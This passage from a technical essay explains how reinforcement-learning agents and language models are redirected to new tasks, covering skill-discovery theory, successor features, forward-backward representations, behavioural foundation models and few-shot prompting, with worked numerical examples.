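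With three states, every distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for spending all the time in one state. Most environments allow only some of these points. A robot that sometimes falls over, for instance, can't spend all its time upright. If two distributions are achievable, so is every point on the line between them, because the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between the two policies. The achievable distributions therefore form a convex shape with flat sides, called a polytope.

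The score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it rises at a constant rate in one direction across the polytope. The farthest point in that direction is a corner, or one of a set of tied points forming an edge or face that includes a corner. So for any state-based reward, at least one optimal policy is at a corner. Every corner is also optimal for some reward. An agent with one policy for each corner could therefore maximise any such reward by picking the right policy. But there can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is over a million for 4 actions and 10 states.

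### The adaptation objective

Suppose an agent starts with distribution ρ, learns the reward r, and moves to a new distribution ρ\*. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost as

cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ\* of [ max over ρ⁺ of E_ρ⁺[r] − E_ρ\*[r] + D(ρ\* ‖ ρ) ],

where ρ\* and ρ⁺ range over the polytope and E_ρ[r] is the score of distribution ρ. The difference between the two scores is the regret, or how far the agent still falls short of the best achievable score after adapting. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)). It is zero if p and q are the same and large if p puts a lot of time into states that q seldom visits. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An agent can stay near its start and accept some regret, or go all the way to the optimum and pay the full divergence. The cost is that of the cheapest compromise.

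Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the start that minimises this cost for the worst-case reward:

min over ρ, max over r, of cost(ρ, r) = max over p(w) of I(s; w).

Here w is a skill, p(w) is the probability of choosing it, and I(s; w) is the mutual information between skills and states, which DIAYN and similar methods are designed to maximise. The best starting distribution is the average state distribution of the resulting skills, which an agent can produce by picking a skill at random according to p(w) and following it. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), the paper that introduced DIAYN, justifies the objective on the grounds that a skill should control which states the agent visits. DIAYN also includes a reward for acting as randomly as possible within each skill, but the theorem does not include this reward.

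The result is surprising because maximising mutual information pushes skills apart, whereas a good start should be close to everything. The proof begins by fixing ρ and r and finding the best compromise, which multiplies each state's share by e^r(s) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition gives

cost(ρ, r) = max over ρ⁺ of E_ρ⁺[r] − ln Σ ρ(s) e^r(s).

For any target ρ⁺, the reward with the highest adaptation cost is r(s) = ln ρ⁺(s) − ln ρ(s), which is largest in the states that the target visits much more often than the start ρ does. The cost is then D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The worst reward is therefore the one whose target is furthest from the start, and the best start minimises the distance to its furthest achievable target. Siting a fire station to minimise the distance to the most remote house is the same kind of problem.

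The last step is a classical result by Gallager and Ryabko, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes as giving the "radius" of a family of distributions. Mutual information is the average divergence of the skills from their average. To maximise it, a learner gives all the probability to the skills furthest from the average, but this moves the average towards them. The process settles when every skill in use is equally far from the average and no achievable distribution is further. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that only one such average exists when the mutual information is finite.

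The formula for the best compromise doesn't include the polytope's constraints, so it may give a distribution that the agent can't achieve. The theorem still holds, because restricting the agent's options can only raise the adaptation cost, and that cost can't exceed D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), since the agent can always move all the way to the achievable optimum.

### Optimal policies that no skill covers

Skills that maximise mutual information always lie at corners, so each is optimal for some reward. But Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that these skills generally don't cover every corner. Unless an unusual number of corners are equally far from the average, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, and any further labels produce duplicates. In the case with 10 states, there are at most 10 skills for up to a million corners. Including actions in the mutual information doesn't fix this, and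 neither does training a separate policy to repeat each combination of state and action.

Maximizing mutual information can miss a skill that is optimal for some reward. Suppose an agent has three buttons, and each moves it to one of three states at random, with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for button A, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for B and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for C. Mutual information is highest when the agent has two skills, "always press A" and "always press B", with equal probability. Their average state distribution is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The KL divergence from this average is 0.31 nats for A and B but only 0.04 for C, so C gets no probability. Yet if the reward is 1 in the third state and 0 elsewhere, pressing C is optimal, with an expected reward of 0.2, while A and B each give 0.1.

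This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, because an agent that starts from the average needs very little adaptation to reach C. But Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object in *Task Adaptation from Skills* that skill-discovery methods usually start from one of the learned skills. In the button example, C is 0.42 nats from either skill, more than nine times as far as from the average. Yang and colleagues therefore define a worst-case adaptation cost that depends on the divergence between the best distribution for a task and the nearest learned skill. They also show that maximum mutual information does not guarantee distinct skills. If many corners are equally far from the average, a well-spread set of skills and a set containing near-duplicates can have the same mutual information.

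They then replace KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Under KL divergence, two skills that stay in different states are infinitely far apart, even if the states are neighbours. A procedure called PWSEP uses Wasserstein distance to place each new skill as far as possible from every mixture of the earlier ones. In theory it finds every corner in as many rounds as there are corners, which solves a problem that Eysenbach and colleagues had left open, although a million corners would take a million rounds.

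### How the ranking depends on the weighting of objectives

Suppose that an agent can go straight to any of three states and stay there, and that γ is so close to 1 that the time spent getting there is negligible. The agent can then achieve every point in the triangle. Moving from a start ρ to spending all its time in state i has an adaptation cost of −ln ρ(i) nats. The table compares a uniform start with one that favours the first state.

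| Start | Cost if the target is state 1 | Cost if the target is state 2 or 3 | Worst case | Average if state 1 is the target 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.22 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.43 |

The uniform start does better in the worst case, as the theorem predicts. The best skills here are "go to state 1", "go to state 2" and "go to state 3". Their average is uniform, and their mutual information is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. But the skewed start does better on average if the first state is the target 90 per cent of the time, or at any figure above about 58 per cent.

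If the uniform start represents an untrained agent that moves at random, the table also gives the ratio of trained to untrained cost. For an agent with the skewed start, this ratio is 0.2 when the target is state 1 and 2.1 when it is state 2 or 3. The agent is the same in both cases, so measuring its competence with a single number requires deciding how much to weight each target.

When the task frequencies are known, the best starting behaviour is the average of the behaviours the tasks require, weighted by frequency. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) derives this for decisions with a KL cost, and Grau-Moya (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, notes that the problem is equivalent to one in lossy compression. With frequencies of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the best start is (0.9,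 0.05, 0.05), at an average cost of 0.39 nats. The start that minimises the worst-case cost is also an average of adapted behaviours, but weighted to make the average cost as high as possible. For goal-reaching tasks, *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already found that practising on all goals equally often minimises worst-case regret.

An experimenter who doesn't know the frequencies might draw rewards at random, but this also requires choosing a distribution. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, worked out the best preparation for an agent that can reach every state but can summarise the reward with only one number. If rewards follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the agent does best to compare the rewards in two particular states and go to the better one. If the reward always marks a single goal state, the best summary gives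 each state its own number, so the agent can find any goal.

Ji and colleagues also studied average scores over random rewards, drawing each state's reward independently from a bell curve centred on zero and letting the agent pick its best skill. When the variance of each reward equals the number of states, the agent's average score is at least about half the mutual information in nats. In the three-state example, this guarantees an average of at least 0.54, and the actual average is 1.47.

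This guarantee doesn't mean that agents with more mutual information adapt better. Ji and colleagues give a counterexample in which two reliable skills carry more information than three unreliable ones but are less useful. To illustrate with numbers, suppose one agent can go to either of two states with certainty. Another can aim for any of three but reaches its target only 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise lands in one of the other two at random. The mutual information is 0.69 nats for the reliable agent and 0.46 for the unreliable one. With the same random rewards as before, the reliable agent's average score is 0.98 and the unreliable agent's is 1.03, because the third option more than makes up for the misses.

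If rewards favour some states over others, the guarantee fails altogether, and skills can carry any amount of information and still be almost useless. In a continuous environment, for example, an agent might have a huge number of distinguishable skills that all stay in one tiny region, where a smoothly varying reward is nearly constant. Similarly, knowing many ways of lying on the floor would be of little help to an agent whose task was to walk.

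### How reward scale affects the ranking

The adaptation objective adds regret, measured in units of reward, to a divergence measured in nats. Multiplying every reward by five doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes regret five times as expensive relative to movement. In the three-state example, if the reward is R in target state i and zero elsewhere, the cost is

R − ln(1 − ρ(i) + ρ(i)eᴿ).

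From the uniform start with R = 1, the agent best balances regret against divergence by spending only 58 per cent of its time in the target state. The adaptation cost is 0.55, of which 0.42 is regret and 0.12 is divergence (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). With R = 5, the agent spends 99 per cent of its time in the target state, and the cost of 1.09 is nearly all divergence.

Scale alone can reverse the ranking of two starts. Suppose that state 1 is the target half the time and the other two states a quarter of the time each:

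| Reward in the target state | Average cost from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | Average cost from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.23 |

The skewed start is better with the small reward and worse with the large one, although the tasks and their frequencies are the same. With small rewards the agent barely moves from any start, so being badly placed for states 2 and 3 matters little. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) expresses the exchange rate as a parameter α. An agent with α = 0 keeps its prior behaviour, and one with infinite α always takes the best action. Eysenbach and colleagues in effect set the rate to 1. Their theorem avoids the problem of scale by allowing rewards of any size, and in this example the worst case is a reward that grows without limit. The costs of 1.10, 0.22 and 2.30 nats are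 the formula's limits as R increases.

### What the idealised adaptation step leaves out

Eysenbach and colleagues note that their objective corresponds to a single step of natural gradient descent on the state distribution. The size of an ordinary gradient step depends on how much the network's weights change, whereas the size of this step depends on how much the distribution over states changes. To compute it, an agent would need to know how each change to its weights would affect which states it visits, which would probably require exploring the environment. They call this learning algorithm very strong and hypothetical.

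The step also requires the agent to know the reward in every state, since it multiplies each state's share by e^r(s). The KL cost greatly understates the trial and error that URLB agents need to find the reward. With one rewarded state among three, the KL cost from a uniform start is 1.10 nats, and an agent that checks states at random needs three tries on average. With one among a million, the KL cost rises only to 13.8 nats, but the agent needs a million tries on average. Nats therefore don't convert to environment steps at a fixed rate, and skill discovery's poor results on URLB don't contradict its optimality under this theorem.

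Real networks are also more limited than the theorem's learner, which can use separate weights for every skill. When skills share weights, improving one may make another worse. Eysenbach and colleagues add that a network may be unable to produce some distributions the environment allows, which would leave holes in the polytope or split it in two.

For a test of competence, the most serious omission is any knowledge the agent doesn't show in its behaviour. Adaptation cost depends only on the starting distribution, the reward and what the environment permits. The maze-runner with stored routes and the one with a map therefore have the same adaptation cost for every reward, even if they would respond very differently to retraining.

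## Agents that take the new reward as an input

URLB agents have to train again for each new reward. Other agents take a description of the reward as an input alongside their observations. An experimenter can redirect such an agent by changing this input without changing the weights, much as a user redirects a language model by changing the prompt. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. Because it involves no further training steps, experimenters need another way to measure how much adaptation a new reward requires. An agent that can already perform the task may also fail because the description it receives selects the wrong behaviour.

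### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step of an agent's experience by a short list of numbers φ, called features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

The weights w define the task. An animal's weights for food and water, for example, change as it becomes hungry or thirsty. The value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect afterwards, with later rewards discounted. Because w stays the same at every step, it factors out of the sum:

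Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

Here the successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected total of each feature the agent collects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. They do not depend on w. An agent can learn them the way a critic learns values, using each feature in place of the reward.

Suppose an agent in a game like Monster Gridworld records two features, the number of apples and the number of shields it collects. Action A leads to (3, 1), or three apples and one shield, and action B leads to (1, 4). If only apples count, the weights are (1, 0), so A is worth 3, B is worth 1, and the agent chooses A. If only shields count, the weights are (0, 1), so A is worth 1, B is worth 4, and the agent chooses B. The agent can change goals without learning anything new because it had already predicted what both actions lead to.

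Now suppose the new task rewards standing next to a wall. Neither feature records walls, so no choice of weights can express the task. The agent may be able to walk to a wall, but we can't use w to direct it there. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), proves that some performance guarantees hold even when the reward is not an exact weighted sum of the features, but the weights still can't express the part of the reward that the features leave out.

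The predictions also assume that the agent returns to its old policy after the first action. With weights of (−1, 0), which penalise apples, the agent would choose B and collect one apple, although a different policy might avoid apples altogether. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing ψ for several policies, each learned on a different task. At every step, the agent works out the value of each action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If its estimates are exact, it does at least as well as the best stored policy. Compared with the optimal policy for the new task,

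loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε),

where the distance is between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has practised, φ_max is the largest size of the feature list and ε is the error in the value estimates. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, weights of length 1 and exact estimates, no policy can earn more than 10. A new task at a distance of 0.1 then costs the agent at most 2.

In one experiment, agents moved through four rooms containing three classes of object, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 consecutive tasks. The successor-feature agent collected more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused its old policies in a simpler way, which collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. These agents kept learning during each task, so their scores reflect both redirection and further training. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained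 on four target positions and also improved at reaching eight others it had never practised. But the agent's features were the arm's distances from all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the terms needed to specify the new tasks.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need for anyone to choose features. Their agent learns two networks, F and B, and each outputs a list of d numbers. F (for "forward") takes a state s, an action a and a task vector z, and represents what will follow. B (for "backward") takes a state s′ and represents the ways of reaching it. Training adjusts both networks until the product

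F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

approximates how often the agent will visit s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. Later visits count for less, and the figure is relative to how common s′ is in the training data. Training uses recorded movements and randomly chosen task vectors, but no rewards.

When someone specifies a reward r, the agent computes the task vector by averaging over recorded states, and reads off its policy from F:

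z = average of r(s) B(s)

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

This works because an action's value is the sum, over all states, of expected visits times reward. If F · B gives the visits, the sum reduces to F(s, a, z) · z. The policy therefore picks the action with the highest value under its own predictions, which is the condition for an optimal policy. Touati and Ollivier prove that the policy is optimal for any bounded reward if the two networks fit exactly.

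Suppose the data contain four states, for which B gives (4, 0), (0, 4), (2, 2) and (2, 2). A reward of 1 in the first state and 0 elsewhere gives z = (1, 0). If F predicts (3, 1) for action A and (1, 4) for action B, the agent chooses A. Unlike in the apples example, F takes z as an input, so these predictions are for a policy that pursues the new reward.

But if the reward is 1 in the third state and −1 in the fourth, the two contributions cancel and z = (0, 0). Every action then has a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one state over the other. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that "any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0". A small d also blurs rewards in space. In a gridworld with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

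The task vector can nonetheless express goals that nobody specified during training. Setting z = B(g) sends the agent to state g. Subtracting a multiple of B(h) makes it avoid state h on the way, and B(g) + B(k) sends it to whichever of g and k is closer. Touati and Ollivier demonstrated these combinations in mazes, with a robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, where vectors of about 100 numbers were enough for the agent to navigate from the screen's pixels. The agent reached single goals as well as one trained specifically for that purpose.

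### How well does it work?

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, compared the forward-backward method (FB) with ten kinds of successor features, each with a policy network that takes the weights as an input. They used 13 tasks in a maze and with three simulated bodies (Walker, Quadruped and a runner called Cheetah). All the agents learned from data that exploring agents had already recorded, so the differences between them didn't come from how well they explored. For each task, the trained agents received 10,000 states labelled with rewards, except in the maze, where they received the goal itself.

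For comparison, they trained TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, separately on each task, using the same recordings with the task's rewards attached. FB reached 81 per cent of TD3's score on average, and 85 per cent on the data collected by RND. The next best method, at 74 per cent, used Laplacian features, which give similar values to states that closely follow one another. TD3 had only these recordings to learn from, unlike URLB's expert, so the 81 per cent is relative to what TD3 could learn from that data.

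In the maze, several methods learned features that amounted to the agent's coordinates, x and y, and failed at reaching goals. Coordinates describe the agent's position completely, but a weighted sum of them, ax + by, always increases in one direction, so it can send the agent towards an edge but never to a point in the middle. An agent that fails with these features may therefore still know exactly where it is. Other features do far better with just as few numbers. On a ring of n positions, for example, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle are enough to specify all n goals.

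Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. For a world with 100 states and 4 actions, it needs at least 400, and for a continuous world it needs infinitely many. If it has fewer, its predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount.

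They also found a problem with training. F predicts the results of policies that are defined by F, so the policies change as F learns, and F's training target changes with them. In a world with only three states and three actions, FB had not converged after 100,000 updates. Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts only the results of the behaviour that produced the data. This gives training a fixed target, and in the same small world the errors fell to about one in ten million. At test time, the agent makes a single step of improvement on the recorded behaviour by choosing the action that would be best if it followed that behaviour afterwards.

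Even so, the agent's average score was higher than FB's in eight of ten groups of tasks, although some differences were within the noise. It scored 645 on Quadruped, where FB scored 246, and 379 on Walker, where FB scored 400. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented all the methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also reports competitive results from a simpler method, which predicts an encoding of the next state and adds a term that keeps the encodings from collapsing.

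### A humanoid that takes rewards as prompts

Researchers call an agent of this kind a behavioural foundation model if it learns without rewards and can then supply a reasonable policy for a wide range of rewards. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. Thirty times a second, the agent observes 358 numbers and sets 69.

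Most random movement in a body this complicated ends in a fall, and a finite z can't cover every possible behaviour. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore used 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours' worth, to steer the repertoire towards human movement. The recordings contain body positions but no rewards or motor commands. The model encodes each recording as a task vector by averaging B over its states. A discriminator network learns to distinguish recorded states from the agent's own, given the task vector. The policy is trained both to maximise F · z and to produce states that the discriminator classifies as recorded. Pretraining took 30 million steps in the simulator.

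Meta Motivo averaged 61 per cent of the score of TD3 agents trained from scratch on each of 45 reward functions, which covered slow and fast movements at various heights. A larger version with 288 million weights reached 72 per cent. The comparison slightly favours TD3, since its figure is the best of five runs and Meta Motivo's is an average. Meta Motivo took about 7 seconds to label states with the new reward, 3 seconds to compute the task vector and 2 seconds to run the policy for 300 steps. A planner with a perfect model of the simulator scored about 18 per cent higher than Meta Motivo but needed at least half an hour for 300 steps.

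Part of the gap between Meta Motivo and TD3 probably reflects style more than ability. Fifty people compared clips of the two agents and judged that both agents performed the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and TD3 in 4 per cent. But Meta Motivo struggled with movements on the ground, which are very different from those in its motion-capture data. These agents need no rewards in pretraining, but their data still determine which tasks they can be directed to perform.

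### Better policies in the same repertoire

When such an agent performs badly, it may lack the right policy, or the computed task vector may have selected the wrong one. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* tests which is true by freezing the policy network and searching for a better vector. The search changes only the vector, which has at most a few hundred numbers, and leaves the network's millions of weights fixed, so it can select among existing behaviours but can't train new ones.

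The paper introduces two search methods, which both start from the vector z that the agent computes itself. ReLA trains a small extra critic to correct errors in the agent's estimate of the reward, then adjusts z towards higher value. LoLA tries several random variations of z from the same state, runs each for 100 or 250 steps, and moves z towards those that do better than the average of the others. LoLA has to reset the simulator to states the agent has visited, which a physical robot could not do.

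Across 64 tasks, the searches improved scores by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. After 20 episodes, LoLA had gained about 10 per cent on simple bodies and 40 per cent on the humanoid. The agent already had these better policies before the search began. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, starting from the same policy, did much worse. On the humanoid, it destroyed the agent's skills within a few steps and did not quickly recover them.

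The paper also separates two causes of the original shortfall. For each of three kinds of model, it compares two searches for a vector, both from a random start and over 3 million training steps. One search used the true reward and the other used the model's own reconstruction of it. Searches with the true reward found better policies, so the reconstruction lost information about the task. But two of the models improved by 10 to 15 per cent even with the reconstructed reward and the original data. A fully trained model should already have been optimal under those conditions, so some of the shortfall may also come from incomplete pretraining.

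Newer work obtains similar gains without any interaction. The usual way to compute a task vector is least squares, which chooses the z whose reconstructed rewards have the smallest total squared error. This can choose a poor z when reward is rare. Suppose only one of 100 states, the goal, has a reward, which is 1, and only two vectors are available. The first reconstructs the goal's reward as 0.3 and another state's as 0.4, for a total error of 0.65. The second reconstructs the goal's reward correctly but gives 50 other states 0.2 each, for an error of 2. Least squares chooses the first vector, which sends the agent to the wrong state.

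*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) presents BLS, a method that starts from the least-squares estimate of z and adjusts it so that high-reward states rank above low-reward ones, with a penalty for moving too far. This takes about a second and changes only z, leaving the rest of the agent as it was. On nine maze and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate of a model called TD-JEPA from 32.6 to 45.3 per cent, and that of FB from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent. It also improved the humanoid's performance on 42 of 45 tasks.

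Their most striking result comes from HILP, whose features represent how hard it is to get from one state to another. Tu and colleagues trained HILP agents with task vectors of different lengths on one maze, then computed z in both ways for each agent:

| Length of task vector | Success with least squares (%) | Success with BLS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 74.3 | 87.7 |
| 100 | 59.2 | 87.5 |
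| 200 | 25.3 | 82.1 |
| 500 | 9.2 | 79.6 |
| 1000 | 22.0 | 82.7 |

The agents that took a task vector of 500 numbers could hardly navigate when that vector was computed by least squares. With the same weights and a better vector, they succeeded four times in five, so nearly all of their apparent incompetence came from the task encoding.

No encoding method is best on every task. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) proposes another, which reweights the recorded states to correct for the difference between the data and what the chosen policy would visit. When Tu and colleagues applied it to FB, the average success rate barely changed, but success rose from 7.6 to 33.5 per cent on one manipulation task and fell from 69.9 to 51.9 per cent on one maze task. They also gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes per task. LoLA averaged 27.7 per cent and ReLA 20.8, against 28.7 for plain least squares. Rewards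 in these tasks are sparse, so 20 episodes may have given the searches very little information.

### What adaptation costs when only the input changes

For a new task, the agent now mainly needs reward labels. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 per task, a tenth of the 100,000 rewarded steps that URLB allows, and the agent did not have to visit the labelled states again. If the reward is a known formula, a computer can label old recordings in seconds, which removes the trial and error that adds to the steps URLB agents need. If the reward can only be observed by acting, Touati and Ollivier note that the agent would have to explore again to collect labels. Tu and colleagues' method for this case, OpTI-BFM, tracks its uncertainty about the reward and tries the task vectors that look best on optimistic assumptions.

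As with prompting, the ratio of the training needed by a pretrained agent to that needed by an untrained one is not useful here. The studies therefore allow almost no further training and compare the agent's scores with those of an agent trained on the task. Meta Motivo's 61 per cent is such a score, and it does not show how much training would close the remaining gap.

Unlike URLB agents, these agents have no single old objective that retargeting must overcome. But the time needed to retarget them can jump abruptly. It takes a few seconds if the features express the new reward, but if they miss it altogether, the task vector z cannot specify it, however many labels the experimenter provides. Changing the weights might still teach or reveal the behaviour quickly, so failing to get it through z is weak evidence that the agent lacks the skill.

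Success is much stronger evidence. A search over z with frozen weights nearly meets the Codex definition's requirement that no new capabilities be added. The search still supplies some information about the task, and a long search over hundreds of numbers supplies more than a short one. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much the search can achieve by itself.

A search can fail because the agent lacks the required behaviour or because the search missed the task vector that produces it. On a task called cube-double, BLS raised HILP's success rate from 2.8 to 25.6 per cent, so HILP evidently had some of the required behaviour and had been receiving poor task vectors. BLS raised FB's rate only from 1.9 to 3.1 per cent, and either explanation could account for that.

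*ABI* (2026) makes it even harder to tell which part of a system holds the skill. It learns a representation from reward-free data and uses it to guide separate, frozen policies, either by choosing among the actions they propose or by adjusting those actions. If a guided policy succeeds at a new task, it must have proposed suitable actions, or ones close enough to adjust. But the knowledge of which actions serve the new reward may be entirely in the representation.

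## Few-shot prompting as redirection without weight changes

Language models also take their task as text input. A few-shot prompt might contain three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence for the model to translate. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word from everything before it, so the examples change its output. Researchers call this in-context learning, though they disagree about how much the model learns.

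Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the method on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They presented tasks with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a hundred examples could average only about 20 tokens each, compared with about 200 for ten examples. An experimenter can measure how much input redirection requires in examples or in tokens, and the choice matters because ten long passages may use more tokens than a hundred single words.

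Four of their tasks show how differently examples can help. The figures are GPT-3's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

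On symbol removal, the first example raised GPT-3's accuracy by 37 points, and the next 99 raised it by another 22. On multiplication, the first example added 8 points and the rest only 2, presumably because GPT-3 soon identified the task and was then limited by its arithmetic. Examples barely helped with reversed words. GPT-3 may have lacked the skill, because its tokens average about 0.7 of a word, so it seldom processes individual letters.

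Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. They thought it especially likely that GPT-3 learned the word puzzles from the examples, because the puzzles are artificial and it rarely solved them without examples. But GPT-3 would also score low without examples if it could already strip out punctuation and the instruction had not made clear that it should.

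### Examples as evidence about the task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), examples serve to select a task. A model that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. A short biography, for instance, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the model can infer that nationalities are wanted and continue with "Polish". Its prediction is an average over the tasks it might be facing, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

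p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt), summed over tasks.

With only two candidate tasks, and examples that count as independent evidence, the odds on the right one are

odds after n examples = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an example is under the right task than under the wrong one. Suppose this ratio is 4. A model that starts with odds of 1 to 16 on the right task reaches even odds after two examples, since 4² = 16. Another model starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 and needs five, since 4⁵ = 1,024. One further example brings either model to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent.

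Skill appears nowhere in this calculation. Both models might get 95 per cent of cases right once they have settled on the task, and the second might even be the better of the two. The number of examples needed for even odds is

n = log(1 / prior odds) ÷ log(likelihood ratio),

so it measures how unexpected the task is, divided by how clearly each example points to it. With examples that favour the right task only 2 to 1, the same two models need four and ten. The level at which accuracy stops rising is a better guide to skill. If an experimenter instead counts the examples needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy, a high count may mean that the task was unexpected or that the model is only just good enough to get there.

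Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the model's prediction becomes the best possible one for the intended task. The proof requires each example to provide more information about the task than the joins between examples obscure. Joins obscure the task because ordinary text rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Longer examples provide more information, even when only the question is longer, which is a reason to report the number of tokens as well as the number of examples.

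The proof also assumes that the intended task is among those that generated the pretraining text. To test what happens when it isn't, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five underlying concepts. More examples improved accuracy on those five concepts, but prompting failed on five new ones. If large models behaved the same way, success through prompting would be excellent evidence that a model already had the skill. But large models may be more flexible. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some new tasks by recombining parts of familiar ones.

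Networks also differ in how well they use a prompt. In the same experiments, an LSTM, an older type of network, predicted the pretraining text slightly less well than a 16-layer transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3. But with 64 examples in the prompt, the LSTM scored 96 per cent and the transformer 85 per cent.

The Bayesian account also fits larger models, with one change. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted the formula

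log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

to language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Here N is the number of examples, b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the rate at which further examples lose force. They mostly chose behaviours that the models seldom show unprompted but could easily carry out, such as answering yes or no in an unusual way. Skill was therefore hardly in doubt, and the number of examples depended mainly on expectation. The probability of the target behaviour followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly, then suddenly, then levelling off. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' behaviour on data left out of the fitting.

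Bigelow and colleagues also moved the curve by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity. Steering towards the behaviour reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away from it increased that number. In the formula, steering changes the prior odds but not the evidence from each example.

Because evidence grows less than proportionally with the number of examples, unexpected tasks require many more examples. In the worked case, the two models had to overcome 4 and 10 bits of doubt, and each example supplied 2 bits, so they needed 2 and 5 examples. If the evidence instead grows as 2√N bits (α = 0.5), they need 4 and 25. The second model now needs more than 6 times as many examples as the first, up from 2.5 times, even though the two are equally skilled.

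Language models are not strictly Bayesian, though. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of its data carries no information. Under this property, a learner can't expect its forecast to drift in a known direction as it reads more data of the kind it predicts. Bigelow and colleagues also found that their formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses. The formula helps explain why example counts vary, but it can't reliably recover a model's skill from a single prompt.

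### What the examples convey

If examples mainly identify a task that the model can already do, wrong answers in them might do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six language models, including GPT-3, with 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and usually 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. In three of four comparisons, examples whose labels were all wrong kept between 92 and 100 per cent of the benefit of correctly labelled ones. In the fourth, with the model GPT-J, performance fell by nearly 10 points but remained better than with no examples.

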